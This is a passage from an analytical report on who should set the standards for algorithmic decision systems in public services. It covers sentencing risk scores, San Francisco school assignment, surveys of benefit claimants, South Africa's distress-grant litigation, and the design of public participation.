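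The study does not report how many interviewees preferred each option, and a majority among 13 policymakers would not have shown what homeless people want. The interviewees were also torn about telling clients their place in the queue. One had doubts because the system is so complex, but added that a homeless person would naturally want to know. Another feared that people who learned they faced a ten-year wait would stop engaging with the government.

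### Punishment for the crime or protection from the next one

A judge can base a sentence on what a defendant did and how much blame they bear, or on what they may do next. Suppose a 19-year-old has broken into a garage and a 50-year-old has cheated pensioners out of their savings. The fraudster should serve longer if sentences depend on what each person deserves, but the burglar probably should if they depend on risk, because young people reoffend much more often.

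Supporters defend risk scores largely as a way to shorten sentences. Imprisoning someone who is unlikely to reoffend takes years of their life and gives the public little protection. Judges already guess at how dangerous offenders are, and a tested score should be more accurate and treat the same facts the same way in every courtroom. When Virginia abolished parole in the 1990s, its legislature asked the state's sentencing commission for a tool to identify the lowest-risk quarter of property and drug offenders bound for prison, so that courts could punish them in some other way.

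Many lawyers favour *limiting retributivism*, a compromise that goes back to the criminologist Norval Morris. What the offender deserves sets the outer limits of a sentence, and considerations such as risk determine where it falls between them. The American Law Institute, an influential body of judges and scholars, adopted a version of this in its 2017 revision of its model sentencing code. The compromise works well if the limits are narrow, but if a crime carries anything from two to ten years, most of the sentence may depend on risk.

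In *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (2014), the legal scholar Sonja Starr made the best-known objection to using risk tools in sentencing. Many of these tools count factors such as age, sex, employment, education and family background, so two people who committed the same crime and have the same record can get different scores because one is male or out of work. Starr argued that this punishes people for belonging to a group, and that American constitutional law does not let the state justify such treatment with statistical generalisations, even accurate ones.

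Defenders reply that every prediction, including a judge's own, rests on how similar people have behaved. They can also point out that leaving out sex makes a score too harsh on women, as happened in Broward County. Both points are right, but they are about accuracy. Starr's complaint is about what a court may hold against someone, and a defendant can be blamed for a previous burglary but not for being 19.

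Starr's further argument again concerns the difference between need and gain. A risk score estimates how likely someone is to reoffend, but a judge who wants to protect the public needs to know how much a longer sentence would reduce that likelihood. A high-risk defendant may be no less likely to reoffend after five years in prison than after two.

Virginia's experience suggests that judges still consider what defendants deserve when they are given a risk score. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for less blame, but it is also one of the best predictors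 of reoffending, so a judge who cares about both blame and risk has to override the tool.

The leading American case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser offences, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The trial judge cited a high COMPAS score, among other reasons, and imposed six years in prison. On appeal, Loomis argued that nobody could check a score whose formula was a trade secret, that relying on group data denied defendants an individual sentence, and that the tool should not factor in sex.

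The court rejected all three arguments but attached conditions. Judges may consider a COMPAS score when they divert low-risk offenders from prison, decide whether someone can live safely under supervision, or set the terms of probation. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that contains a score must warn the judge that the formula is secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies had raised questions about its treatment of minorities, and that such tools need constant monitoring.

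These conditions are weaker than they look. If a defendant will go to prison unless the judge diverts them, a judge who refuses diversion because of a high score has in effect used the score to imprison them. The warning calls for caution but does not specify how far judges should discount the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

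The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, which left the ruling in place. Courts and legislators elsewhere have since added restrictions. That year a Kansas appeals court held in *State v. Walls* that a defendant was entitled to see the full risk assessment the judge had relied on. In 2019, after years of objections to earlier versions, Pennsylvania's sentencing commission adopted a tool that flags cases in which the judge should get more information. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. The ban partly matches Starr's position, but it probably doesn't cover a sentencing score that also counts the defendant's convictions.

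### Who gets which school place

School assignment often involves no prediction. San Francisco's system, for example, matches children to schools by fixed rules. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021) compares what the school district wanted from those rules with what families got. The district introduced the system in 2011, largely because the city's neighbourhoods were segregated and neighbourhood schools would be too. It wanted a simple and predictable process, equity and diversity, good schools everywhere, and a sense of community. These aims conflict because a popular school does not have room for all the children who live nearby, those who most want to attend, a mixture from across the city, and those whose local schools are worst.

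Parents ranked as many schools as they liked. At each school, siblings of current pupils had first priority, followed by children from the areas with the lowest test scores. The district then used a variant of the *top trading cycles* algorithm, which lets families trade priority at one school for a place at another they prefer. If Ana has priority at school X but prefers Y, and Ben has priority at Y but prefers X, they swap and both get their first choice. The procedure guarantees an efficient match to families' preferences, but not any particular mix of pupils in a classroom.

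Among 4,594 kindergarten applicants in 2017, 96% of the children given priority for living in disadvantaged areas got their first choice, against 58% of the others. If the standard is family choice, the priority rule worked very well. It looks weaker if the standard is the test results of the schools the children went on to attend. At the average school the priority children attended, 45.0% of third-graders met the expected standard in English, compared with 57.2% at the schools other children attended. The priority children's schools still had better results than a typical school in their own neighbourhoods, where the figure was 31.6%.

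Part of the explanation is that families can only choose schools they can get to. One mother with no car told the researchers that she could not get a kindergartner with special needs up a steep hill in the rain. Touring schools also takes a lot of time. An advisory council of African American parents had warned that black children faced racism in diverse classrooms too. Robertson and colleagues are cautious about causes because the 13 parents they interviewed were mostly well educated and few were poor. But an algorithm that satisfies families' preferences will reproduce segregation if those preferences are segregated. In December 2018 the school board found that segregation had increased since the system began, and voted to replace the system.

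In December 2020 the board of the San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) approved a plan to replace its school lottery by having families choose among the schools in their own zone, according to SFUSD's *SF Board of Education Approves New Student Assignment Policy for Elementary Students* (2020). The pandemic and then a push to close schools delayed the plan, according to The Frisc's *SFUSD replacement for stressful school lottery delayed again*. In 2025 the district postponed it again without setting a new date and kept citywide choice.

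Researchers who worked with the district had meanwhile quantified the trade-offs. *Optimization Meets Participation* compares simulated maps of zones. Only the maps with six or seven large zones reduced both the number of high-poverty schools and the share of historically underserved pupils in them. A map with 18 small zones placed more children in a school within half a mile of home. The final study appeared in November 2026, and *School choice in San Francisco* (Roth, 2026) reproduces its summary. No policy was better than another on every measure. Zones with reserved places reduced segregation and kept schools close to home, but gave families less choice. Citywide choice, with reserved places and priority by distance, could reduce segregation further but made it harder for parents to predict where their child would go.

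Some trade-offs may be smaller than people fear. *School Choice and Segregation* (Rothstein, Umosen and Walters, 2026) simulated a rule in Oakland that gives low-income children priority at schools in high-income areas. Segregation fell substantially, hardly any more families left the district, and the overall share of children offered a place at a school they preferred did not fall. Some children would still lose out, however, because those who live beside a popular school would be less sure of a place there.

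By the time the San Francisco study came out, the school board had changed direction. On 13 October 2026 it voted 5–2 for a system that offers every child a place near home and lets families apply elsewhere only for citywide programmes, such as language immersion. Maxwell (2026), in *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*, reports that the board passed over an option that would also have let families apply to other schools with open places. In a district survey of nearly 3,000 people, 72% said that option would meet their needs, against 48% for the one the board chose. Respondents could approve of both, and such surveys tend to miss families with little time, so the figures don't settle which option families as a whole preferred. They do show that the board put the certainty of a nearby place above a freedom to choose schools that many parents wanted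 to keep.

The board's supporters also argued from equity. They said families with time and money are best at using a choice system to their advantage, and Commissioner Matt Alexander argued that choice lets some children escape weak schools without improving those schools for the children who stay. Robertson and colleagues describe a similar standard, that a district should bring opportunities to disadvantaged children where they live. Parents at the meeting feared that poorer families and those in the city's southeast would lose the chance to leave weak schools. The 2017 data give that fear some support, as about three-quarters of the children who had priority because they lived in disadvantaged areas enrolled in schools outside them. The district promises to invest first in the most underserved neighbourhoods. But SFUSD (2026) puts the final vote on 13 April 2027 and the first assignments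 in the 2028–29 school year, so poorer families may lose access to better schools elsewhere well before the ones near home improve.

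## Deciding who has the authority to set the standard

San Francisco's school board chose guaranteed neighbourhood places over a plan that more survey respondents said would meet their needs. Someone who thinks the board chose the wrong standard can still accept its right to choose, since voters elect its members to make such decisions. Someone else may like the result but object that families had too little say in it. Whether the board had the right to decide is a separate question from whether it chose the correct standard. Philosophers call the right to decide for people who disagree *legitimacy*.

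Knowing the correct standard would not tell us who may impose it. Suppose a programmer at a housing agency reads a convincing argument that a flat should go to the applicant it would help most, and quietly changes the ranking. Even if the argument is sound, nobody gave the programmer that power, and people who would put the neediest first had no chance to reply. Letting whoever is right decide would not settle the matter, because each side thinks it is right. People with the authority to decide can also decide badly. If a council adopts a foolish threshold after a proper vote, its staff should normally apply it while critics campaign to change it.

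The main candidates for the authority to set the standard are elected bodies, experts, the general public and the people affected. Under a fifth approach, no particular group has this authority, and the test is whether everyone could reasonably accept the standard.

### Elected bodies and the law

Elections give every voter an equal say in who decides, and a chance to remove them later. A legislature also has to fund public services, so it is well placed to compare the harm of late benefit payments with, say, the harm of longer hospital waits. *Power to the People?* (2022), which regards participation as useful but limited, accepts that some values are better settled through laws and democratic institutions. It adds that matters such as the coercive enforcement of law need stronger forms of legitimacy.

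Legislators hardly ever see the choices inside a decision system, such as which errors DWP's model for advances looks for. Buying software can give the public even less say in these choices. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, explain how this happens in the United States. When an agency writes a new rule, administrative law generally expects it to give reasons and hear objections. When it buys a machine-learning system, it follows purchasing procedures, which deal with matters such as price and performance. The vendor's developers have already chosen what the system predicts and how it weighs different errors, so the agency acquires a policy that no official debated. COMPAS, for example, came with Northpointe's own boundaries between low, medium and high risk. The policy can also change whenever the vendor updates the model.

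Mulligan and Bamberger propose that agencies treat the purchase of a decision system as policymaking. An agency would bring in technical expertise, justify on the record the choices built into the system, and open them to public input. It would also require a design that shows which settings depend on value judgments, so that officials can revise them later. These steps would give elected bodies more control over software, but they would do less for people whom those bodies can safely ignore. Children, many foreign nationals and prisoners in most American states cannot vote, yet agencies use decision systems on all of these groups.

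### Professionals and experts

Amsterdam's threshold of 0.56 can imply very different views of how harmful a missed case is, depending on the base rate behind the scores. A citizen who votes for 0.56 without knowing this has not expressed a view on that harm. Experts can work out what a threshold implies, and professionals such as social workers have also seen many cases turn out well or badly. These professionals have codes of ethics, and employers or licensing bodies can hold them responsible for their mistakes.

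Experts, however, know much more about what will happen than about whether it is desirable. A statistician can calculate how a lower threshold would affect false positives and false negatives, but statistical training doesn't show whether the trade-off is worthwhile. *From technology to democracy* warns that leaving AI ethics to experts may "depoliticise" questions about social priorities, distributive justice and acceptable risk. The experts may also have a narrow range of experience. In *Which Humans?*, Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025) point out that computing research has historically lacked broad demographic representation, which they want to widen. A more diverse team of developers should have fewer blind spots, but it would still have no mandate from the people its software classifies.

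Defenders of a large role for experts can answer by dividing the work. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which is about AI in public spaces, proposes giving residents power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, with experts contributing within those limits. For benefit advances, a public body could decide how many honest applicants it is willing to delay for each fraudster it catches, and statisticians could turn that number into a threshold. The division is sensible, but technical questions can't always be separated from questions of value. For example, whether a court should predict all arrests or only arrests for violence is partly a question about measurement and partly one about which crimes matter. Whoever explains the options to the public body will also have considerable influence over which one it picks.

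### The general public

One argument for letting the public set the standard is that it pays for these services and most people could need one someday. Surveying a representative sample is cheap, counts everyone equally and makes it harder for a well-organised lobby to dominate. Statistical methods can then turn many people's judgments into a single rule. The worry is that the people a system sorts are usually a minority, so an average of the public's views mostly reflects what everyone else thinks.

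Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, measured how much this matters for welfare benefits. In three surveys, they asked 3,249 people about trading shorter waits for more wrongful refusals. A typical question in the first survey described a public servant who takes eight weeks to decide a benefit claim and an AI program that takes one week less but wrongly rejects 5% more claims. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half answered for themselves. Among the rest, claimants answered as they thought a non-claimant would, and non-claimants answered as they thought a claimant would.

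| | US, February 2022 | UK, September 2022 | US, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants (share claiming benefits) | 987 (20%) | 1,462 (48%) | 800 (50%) |
| Choice | Public servant or AI | Public servant or AI, for Universal Credit | One of two AI programs |
| Wrongful refusals people would accept | 2.4 percentage points for each week saved | 5 percentage points for each week saved | 0.2% more for each 1% cut in waiting time |
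| Claimants compared with non-claimants | 5.9 points less willing to use AI | 5.7 points less willing | About half the weight on speed |
| Non-claimants' predictions of claimants | 6.4 points too willing | 4.2 points too willing | Too much weight on both speed and accuracy |

At least in Britain, claimants predicted non-claimants' answers better than non-claimants predicted theirs. The claimants' estimates were 0.9 points too low, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but in the first American survey they were 4.8 points too low. Non-claimants did not predict detectably better if they had claimed other benefits before, knew claimants or expected to claim soon. Telling participants that a rejected claimant could appeal to a public servant did not significantly change their preferences.

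The British survey also paid people for accurate predictions, but non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI. The survey paid 3p for each answer within five points of the other group's average, up to a total of 60p, so someone who missed by 4.2 points every time would have earned the full amount. This shows that a small reward did not remove the misjudgment, but not whether a larger or stricter one would.

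The gaps between claimants and non-claimants are modest. When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as the public servant, the British answers averaged 45 with a standard deviation of 29 points, several times the average gap between the groups, so many claimants must like AI better than many non-claimants do. In the 2024 survey, claimants gave accuracy about 9% less weight than non-claimants did and speed about 51% less, which makes it harder to explain the gaps by saying that claimants are more afraid of wrongful refusals. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise.

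Even so, the surveys are good evidence for asking claimants what they want rather than guessing from average opinion. If claimants are a fifth of the population and the groups differ by 5.9 points, the average is about one point from what non-claimants want and nearly five from what claimants want. In Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), Dong calls it "a dangerous assumption" that the average represents everybody with a stake.

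The study's findings are stronger support for gathering claimants' views than for giving claimants a vote, because a minister could respond to them by commissioning a survey and still make the decision. The questions covered only wrongly refusing people who deserved the money. They omitted wrongly paying people who did not deserve it, which is the error that taxpayers complain about. All the participants came from Prolific, an online survey platform, so the study also missed claimants who are not online.

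Supporters of relying on public opinion can reply that averaging is only the crudest way to use it. A survey can report claimants' views separately, and citizens may change their minds after hearing from claimants. Both are improvements, but under majority rule the larger group still decides.

### Affected people

According to the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in making it. The principle has obvious appeal when a department decides how long people with no money must wait. Many advocates add that affected people know things others miss. Mihalcea and colleagues warn that developers of child-welfare systems can harm foster youth if they fail to engage them, foster families and caseworkers. If affected people have useful knowledge, an agency should listen to them, but it can do so without giving up any power. Only the all-affected principle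 implies that they should share in the decision.

The principle is hard to apply because somebody first has to say who is affected, a difficulty political theorists call the *boundary problem*. Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, showed how quickly the group of affected people expands. Who is affected depends on what the group decides, which in turn depends on who is in it. The safe course is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which pushes towards giving nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything.

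Decisions in public services can affect several groups with conflicting interests. Taxpayers fund the advances that fraudsters take. A sentencing score affects the defendant, the victim of the last crime, and anyone the defendant might harm in the future. In child protection, parents have reason to fear an unnecessary visit, but their children may need someone to check on them, and some of those children are too young to speak for themselves.

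False positives and false negatives also differ in who can complain about them. A parent whom the system wrongly flagged knows about the investigation and can join a campaign, but a child whom it wrongly passed over doesn't know that a score existed, and future victims of crime cannot know who they are. A committee of people with experience of the system is therefore likely to understand false positives very well and to hear much less about false negatives. This tends to reverse when the system gives out help, since people on a housing list know they are still waiting.

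One reply to the boundary problem is the *all-subjected principle*, which gives a say only to those who have to submit to a decision, rather than to everyone it affects. This would include claimants, who have to wait while DWP checks their requests, but not taxpayers, who only bear a small share of the cost. But it also excludes crime victims, and it takes account of a child's interests only if an adult represents them. Another reply is to match people's influence to their stake in the decision, so that those with most to lose get the most say, but not all of it. For example, claimants might hold real power over how the department treats people it has flagged, while Parliament keeps control of the total budget. Someone still has to judge the size of each stake, so this only partly solves the boundary problem.

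### Standards that everyone could accept

John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that because free people go on disagreeing about religion and morality, those who use state power over them owe them reasons they could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. Reuben Binns applied this to decision systems in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), arguing that whoever runs one should be able to justify its outputs by standards of evidence and fairness that all reasonable people could accept. An agency might justify checking a claim on the grounds that similar claims often turned out to be wrong, if its records are sound, but not on the grounds that people from the claimant's country deserve less.

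Iason Gabriel (2020) argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that AI developers need fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, and do not need to discover the true morality. One way to find such principles is Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, in which people choose a rule without knowing who they will be. Someone who might turn out to be either an honest applicant with no food at home or a well-paid taxpayer has a reason to take both people's interests seriously.

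Too many standards pass this test. A cautious person behind the veil of ignorance might give the flat to A, in case they turn out to be the one in most danger. Another might choose B, because that rule prevents more harm overall. Reasonable people also take either side of the COMPAS dispute. The test is good at ruling out bad reasons, such as contempt for a group, but much worse at choosing among decent ones. Whoever decides which objections count as reasonable also has considerable power.

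In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025) argue that AI should follow principles that come out of a fair process, and that a system must be justifiable to the people it affects as well as to its user. On this view, principles that can't be justified to these people are ruled out, and an actual procedure chooses among the rest. This leaves open whose procedure it should be, though fewer bad answers remain.

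### The case against "democratizing AI"

*Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022), the best-known attack on wider participation, opposes the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI, from development to deployment. Himmelreich makes five objections, some of which are much stronger than others when applied to public services.

Himmelreich argues that the demand for participation rests on weak grounds, because it does not answer any real need for legitimacy. This is plausible for an app that recommends films, which nobody has to use, but much less so for a court or a benefits office, where the state has power over people who cannot go elsewhere. Wielinga and Buijsman, at Delft University of Technology, favour *relational* arguments for participation, which concern how people stand towards one another and do not depend on participation producing better results.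 If some people write the rules and others can only submit to them, the two groups are not equals, even when the rules are good.

Himmelreich's next objection is that participation duplicates existing governance. Britain, for instance, already has a parliament, auditors and courts, so it would be odd to create a separate democratic process for software. The reply is that these institutions often do not scrutinise the software. An agency can buy a system without any policy debate or, as DWP does, keep the details secret. But these gaps could equally be a reason to repair the existing institutions.

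Participation also takes time and money, and Himmelreich argues that this leads to injustices. It would be unfair, for instance, if a single mother on benefits had to give up her evenings to fix a system that a salaried team built. *The urban right to AI* answers that cities already pay for consultation on physical infrastructure, and that they should compare the cost of participation with the cost of a harmful system. It would scale the effort to the risk and include compensation for participants in the cost. This answer is reasonable for a large welfare system, but not for every small tool a town hall uses.

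The fourth objection is that democratization is morally myopic, meaning that it leads to oversights by the public and creates new moral problems. A popular process could overlook a case like the child whom nobody visited. But small teams of specialists also overlook things, as when developers used health spending as a proxy for medical need. Myopia therefore seems to be a reason to choose participants carefully and check their work, whoever they are.

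Himmelreich makes what is probably the hardest objection to answer, that participation is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. Residents of Los Angeles could choose between equal access and equal results for homeless people, but their choice would not add any flats. Similarly, a committee on risk scores cannot change where the police patrol. Pandey and Saxena want affected people to have more power, but they find a similar problem: agencies have become very good at documenting what communities say without letting it constrain them. They conclude that participants need authority, while Himmelreich concludes that reformers should put their effort elsewhere.

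Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) defend the wider project of democratizing AI in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They contend that eight common sceptical arguments seem plausible at first but are misconceptions. The two sides may be closer than their titles suggest, since Himmelreich himself proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. An agency that had to publish its error weights, defend them before a legislature and answer challenges from claimants would give both sides much of what they want. They would still disagree about whether claimants should also help set the standard.

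### What a court can forbid: South Africa's distress grant

The authority to set a standard usually has legal limits, and South Africa's courts are now deciding what those limits are for automated vetting. The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults aged 18 to 59 who could not support themselves. It now pays R370 a month, about $23. New regulations in April 2022 tightened the criteria and made applications online-only. Between March and April 2022, the number of approved applicants fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million.

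The system applies fixed rules. It checks whether the applicant is in government databases, such as those of taxpayers and people with unemployment insurance. It also checks with the bank how much money came into the applicant's account that month. If the total was more than R624, the system treats the applicant as having enough to live on, even if the money was a loan or belonged to a relative. An applicant could appeal, but could not submit new evidence.

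The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, which organises working-class communities, took the government to court. Grant applicants filed affidavits describing how the checks had wrongly excluded them, and the government did not contest this evidence. The applicants supplied knowledge that the databases lacked, but they needed a lawsuit to get anyone to act on it.

The National Treasury, speaking for the taxpayer, argued that the tax base was small, that money for the grant had to come out of something else, and that a scheme of this size needed strict safeguards against fraud and mistaken payments. Judge Leonard Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, agreed that safeguards were necessary but said they had to be reasonable and fair, and that the government could not use them to save money by excluding people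 entitled to the grant. Officials estimated that 18.3 million people were eligible, while the budget covered 10.5 million.

The judge struck down the rules that authorised the database and bank checks, required online applications and barred new evidence on appeal. "Income" would now mean regular money from work, business or investments. The ruling does not forbid automation. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful, but the state has to monitor whether they respect the constitution.

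Legislation gives the Minister of Social Development the power to make the grant's rules, with the agreement of the Minister of Finance. Judge Twala also held that this agreement concerns the budget and does not entitle the Treasury to dictate rules that hold down the number of recipients. The court declared the R370 payment and the R624 limit unconstitutional because they had lost value and fallen below the food poverty line. It gave the Minister of Social Development four months to produce a plan for raising them, rather than setting new amounts itself.

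A judge who declares a grant too small comes close to writing the budget, without having to face voters or raise taxes. *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the government told the appeal hearing the expansion would cost up to R139 billion a year. In 2024 the Treasury had told the lower court that the state spent R250 billion a year on all social grants. Twala had found the government's earlier cost estimates highly speculative, and relied on a Constitutional Court judgment under which courts make the government explain its policies but do not take over its work. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) defends this kind of role, and treats the power to contest decisions collectively as an important guardrail against arbitrary and exclusionary ones. That power matters especially where individual appeals achieve little.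 *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the applicants' claim that the databases were wrong 33% of the time and that 99% of internal appeals failed.

The limits are not yet final. Damons (2025), in *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*, reports that Twala gave the government permission to appeal because of the case's "complexity and seriousness". The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026, and its judges questioned whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, reports that the court had not ruled by 25 November. About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028. A permanent basic income policy is ready for the Cabinet, but the Treasury has insisted on waiting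 for the judgment.

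## Choosing who takes part, when, and with what influence

South Africa's grant applicants knew how the database checks went wrong, but the rules were in force for more than two years before a court acted on that knowledge. An agency that wants such knowledge earlier has to ask people to take part, and the choices it makes before the first meeting strongly affect the result. *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (2006), by the political scientist Archon Fung, compares participatory schemes by who takes part, how they communicate and reach decisions, and how much authority those decisions have. Arnstein's ladder covers only the last of these.

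An agency can answer each question separately. DWP could post an online questionnaire about its advances model and remain free to ignore the replies. It could instead select 12 claimants by lot, let them hear evidence over two weekends, and promise to use the threshold they choose, within a fixed budget for checks. Some combinations are bad, such as an open meeting with binding power, which gives the decision to whoever is free to attend.

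### Filling the seats

Open invitations are cheap and formally exclude nobody, but they attract people with strong views, spare time and some confidence in dealing with officials. The same bias can appear among paid staff. In *The Situate AI Guidebook*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) quote a frontline worker who feared that voluntary meetings about AI would draw a "self-selecting group" and wanted the agency to make attendance compulsory. An agency can't compel claimants to attend, so it has to find those who wouldn't respond to an open invitation, perhaps through food banks and advice centres.

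An agency that appoints the members can make sure they include people with rare but important experiences. For a child-protection tool, it might choose a parent it investigated needlessly and a young adult it failed to protect as a child. But officials may pick people they already know and get on with. Pandey and Saxena cite an argument that participation remains arbitrary as long as developers decide whom to include. Publishing the selection criteria helps, and letting an outside body choose probably helps more.

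Organisations such as tenants' unions and disability groups can also elect delegates. These delegates have members to consult and perhaps staff who can read a technical report, and the agency can't dismiss them. But they are less likely to speak for people who belong to no organisation, including most applicants for an emergency advance. A group that depends on the agency's grants may also hesitate to oppose it.

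Random selection gives everyone on a list the same chance of being invited and prevents officials from choosing who takes part, but it can easily miss a minority. If 5% of adults claim a benefit, a panel of 24 drawn at random from all adults has a 29% chance of including no claimants. The agency can draw from its own list of claimants, but that list omits people who never managed to apply, such as South Africans who could not apply online.

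Who takes part also depends on who accepts the invitation. Suppose half of all claimants are at ease with officials, and 8% of them accept, compared with 2% of the rest. Four-fifths of the volunteers will then be at ease with officials. Organisers can correct for age or sex when they choose among the volunteers, but they can't correct for fear of the benefits office in the same way, because no register records it. A lottery among affected people, with a few appointed seats for experiences it would miss, is probably the best compromise for most decision systems.

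### Staff and advocates as stand-ins

Agencies often let caseworkers, charities or housing providers speak for affected people, because these groups are easy to reach, already have salaries, and have seen many cases. *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025) describes 90-minute workshops with two social service agencies, in which practitioners sketched AI tools that could help them. This is a sensible way to learn what caseworkers need, but it can't show what their clients would object to.

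In the benefit surveys by Dong and colleagues, people who knew claimants were not detectably better at predicting claimants' views. The surveys did not test caseworkers, who know far more about claimants but also have interests of their own. A housing provider may prefer tenants who are easy to manage, while someone in crisis needs a rule that favours people in crisis.

An agency leader told Kawakami and colleagues that staff used to say the community was informing their work, but then realised that the people informing it were not necessarily those affected by their decisions. Sometimes an agency can only ask an advocate, as with very young children. It should then record that an advocate spoke for them, so that nobody later counts the advocate as an affected person.

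### Pay, access and training

Officials are paid to attend meetings, so unpaid participation is hardest on the poorest people taking part. The community advocates in the same study wanted payment, a choice between meeting in person and commenting online, and a report on what came of the discussion. One said that when agencies claim to have engaged the community, "there's no follow up or follow through from those conversations".

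Paying people to take part can reduce their benefits. If a benefit falls by 55p for every pound earned, a £100 fee is worth only £45 to the claimant, and declaring it might trigger a check. Organisers need to work out how to handle this before they offer the money, and they also need to provide for travel, childcare and interpreters.

Some people also need protection to speak freely. A parent under supervision may not want to criticise an agency that can ask a court to remove their children. Staff can feel similar but milder pressure. Two frontline workers suggested that colleagues first meet among themselves and write down their concerns, then take them to managers and developers, and affected people could do the same.

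Participants need enough training to know what the system predicts and what each setting would do to people like them. A table of 100 applicants can often show them this, without a course in statistics. The trainer chooses the examples, so it is safer to use someone from outside the agency, or two people who disagree about the system.

### Decision rules and authority

Kawakami and colleagues first planned to require workshop members to reach a consensus before a project could proceed. Their participants thought this impractical and unnecessary because colleagues with different values would continue to disagree. The effect of a consensus rule depends on what happens when there is no consensus. One member can keep a system going if rejecting it requires unanimity, or block it if approving it does. Under majority voting, three claimants on a committee of 12 can lose every vote.

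Citizen participation often has little effect because it is disconnected from policymaking, according to the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*. An agency can reduce this risk with little effort by writing down what participants may decide, who can overrule them, and when officials must reply and give reasons. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) proposes four documents for this stage. The terms of reference set the scope, timeframe and authority of the discussion. The other three cover who is included and why, the rules for discussion and evidence, and the choice of facilitators.

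Such documents can also exclude an option before anyone has raised it. Pandey and Saxena analysed 22 documents about three American systems. They argue that public bodies record the kinds of input that fit their categories, such as attendance counts and coded feedback, and filter out demands not to use a system at all. Their evidence is mostly official texts, so it shows what agencies wrote down better than what influenced them in private. Still, terms of reference that cover only "improving the model" exclude the option of having no model. An agency willing to accept that option should include it in the terms of reference.

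### What people can still change at each stage

| Stage | Still open | Usually settled already |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Whether to use software at all; the target | The law and the overall budget |
| Procurement | The vendor's duties; access to test results; the right to change settings or leave | The decision to buy something |
| Model building | Variables, weights on errors, fairness measure | The target and most of the data |
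| Piloting | The threshold, staff guidance and appeals; whether to launch | Most of the design |
| Review | Whether to continue; how to compensate people | The harm done so far |

Agencies tend to involve outsiders late, at the stages near the bottom of this table. An advocate told Kawakami and colleagues that engagement gets delayed until "the feedback is provided but the tool is already created". They also cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which used a fraud-detection system for more than two years before realising that it had wrongly flagged over 90% of its cases.

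Sometimes people inside the agency can see the problem at the start. A developer in the study recalled managers proposing, as a "cool thing we could do", a model to find fraud where nobody yet suspected any. The developer expected it to produce more referrals than anyone could investigate.

Before a system is tested, nobody knows its error rates, so people consulted early have to judge an abstract idea. In a pilot they can see real letters, delays and mistakes, but by then the agency has spent money and made promises. It makes sense to involve people at both points, and to keep open the option of cancelling the project until the pilot ends.

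Procurement gets too little attention, perhaps because it is seen as legal work. Pandey and Saxena argue that procurement and design choices in Allegheny County had shut out the community before any engagement began. *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (Saxena, Kahn and colleagues, 2025) discusses contract clauses that would require vendors to hold public consultations or design workshops. Amsterdam's procurement strategy requires vendors to show how they will engage citizens throughout a project, although the city was still testing how to evaluate such requirements.

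A vendor that runs its own consultation has an interest in the result. A contract that lets the agency see test results, change the threshold and leave without a penalty may benefit participants more than a compulsory workshop. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that evidence that participatory design leads to responsible AI is limited.

### The Situate AI Guidebook

The Situate AI Guidebook is meant for the earliest stage, when an agency is deciding whether to develop or adopt an AI tool. Most other toolkits are designed for use after that decision. Kawakami and colleagues produced the guidebook between November 2022 and June 2023 with 32 people: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and 11 community advocates. They worked with four American public agencies and three advocacy groups. Participants first suggested questions that an agency should discuss,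 and only then saw and commented on the questions from earlier sessions.

This produced 132 questions, with 52 on goals and intended use, 38 on social and legal matters, 24 on governance within the organisation, and only 18 on data and modelling. The questions include what new problems would arise elsewhere if the tool improved its target outcome perfectly, and whether the people affected could take legal action. The researchers also describe how a discussion about involving the community led to the question of whether the tool weights false positives and false negatives according to what each mistake means for the people affected.

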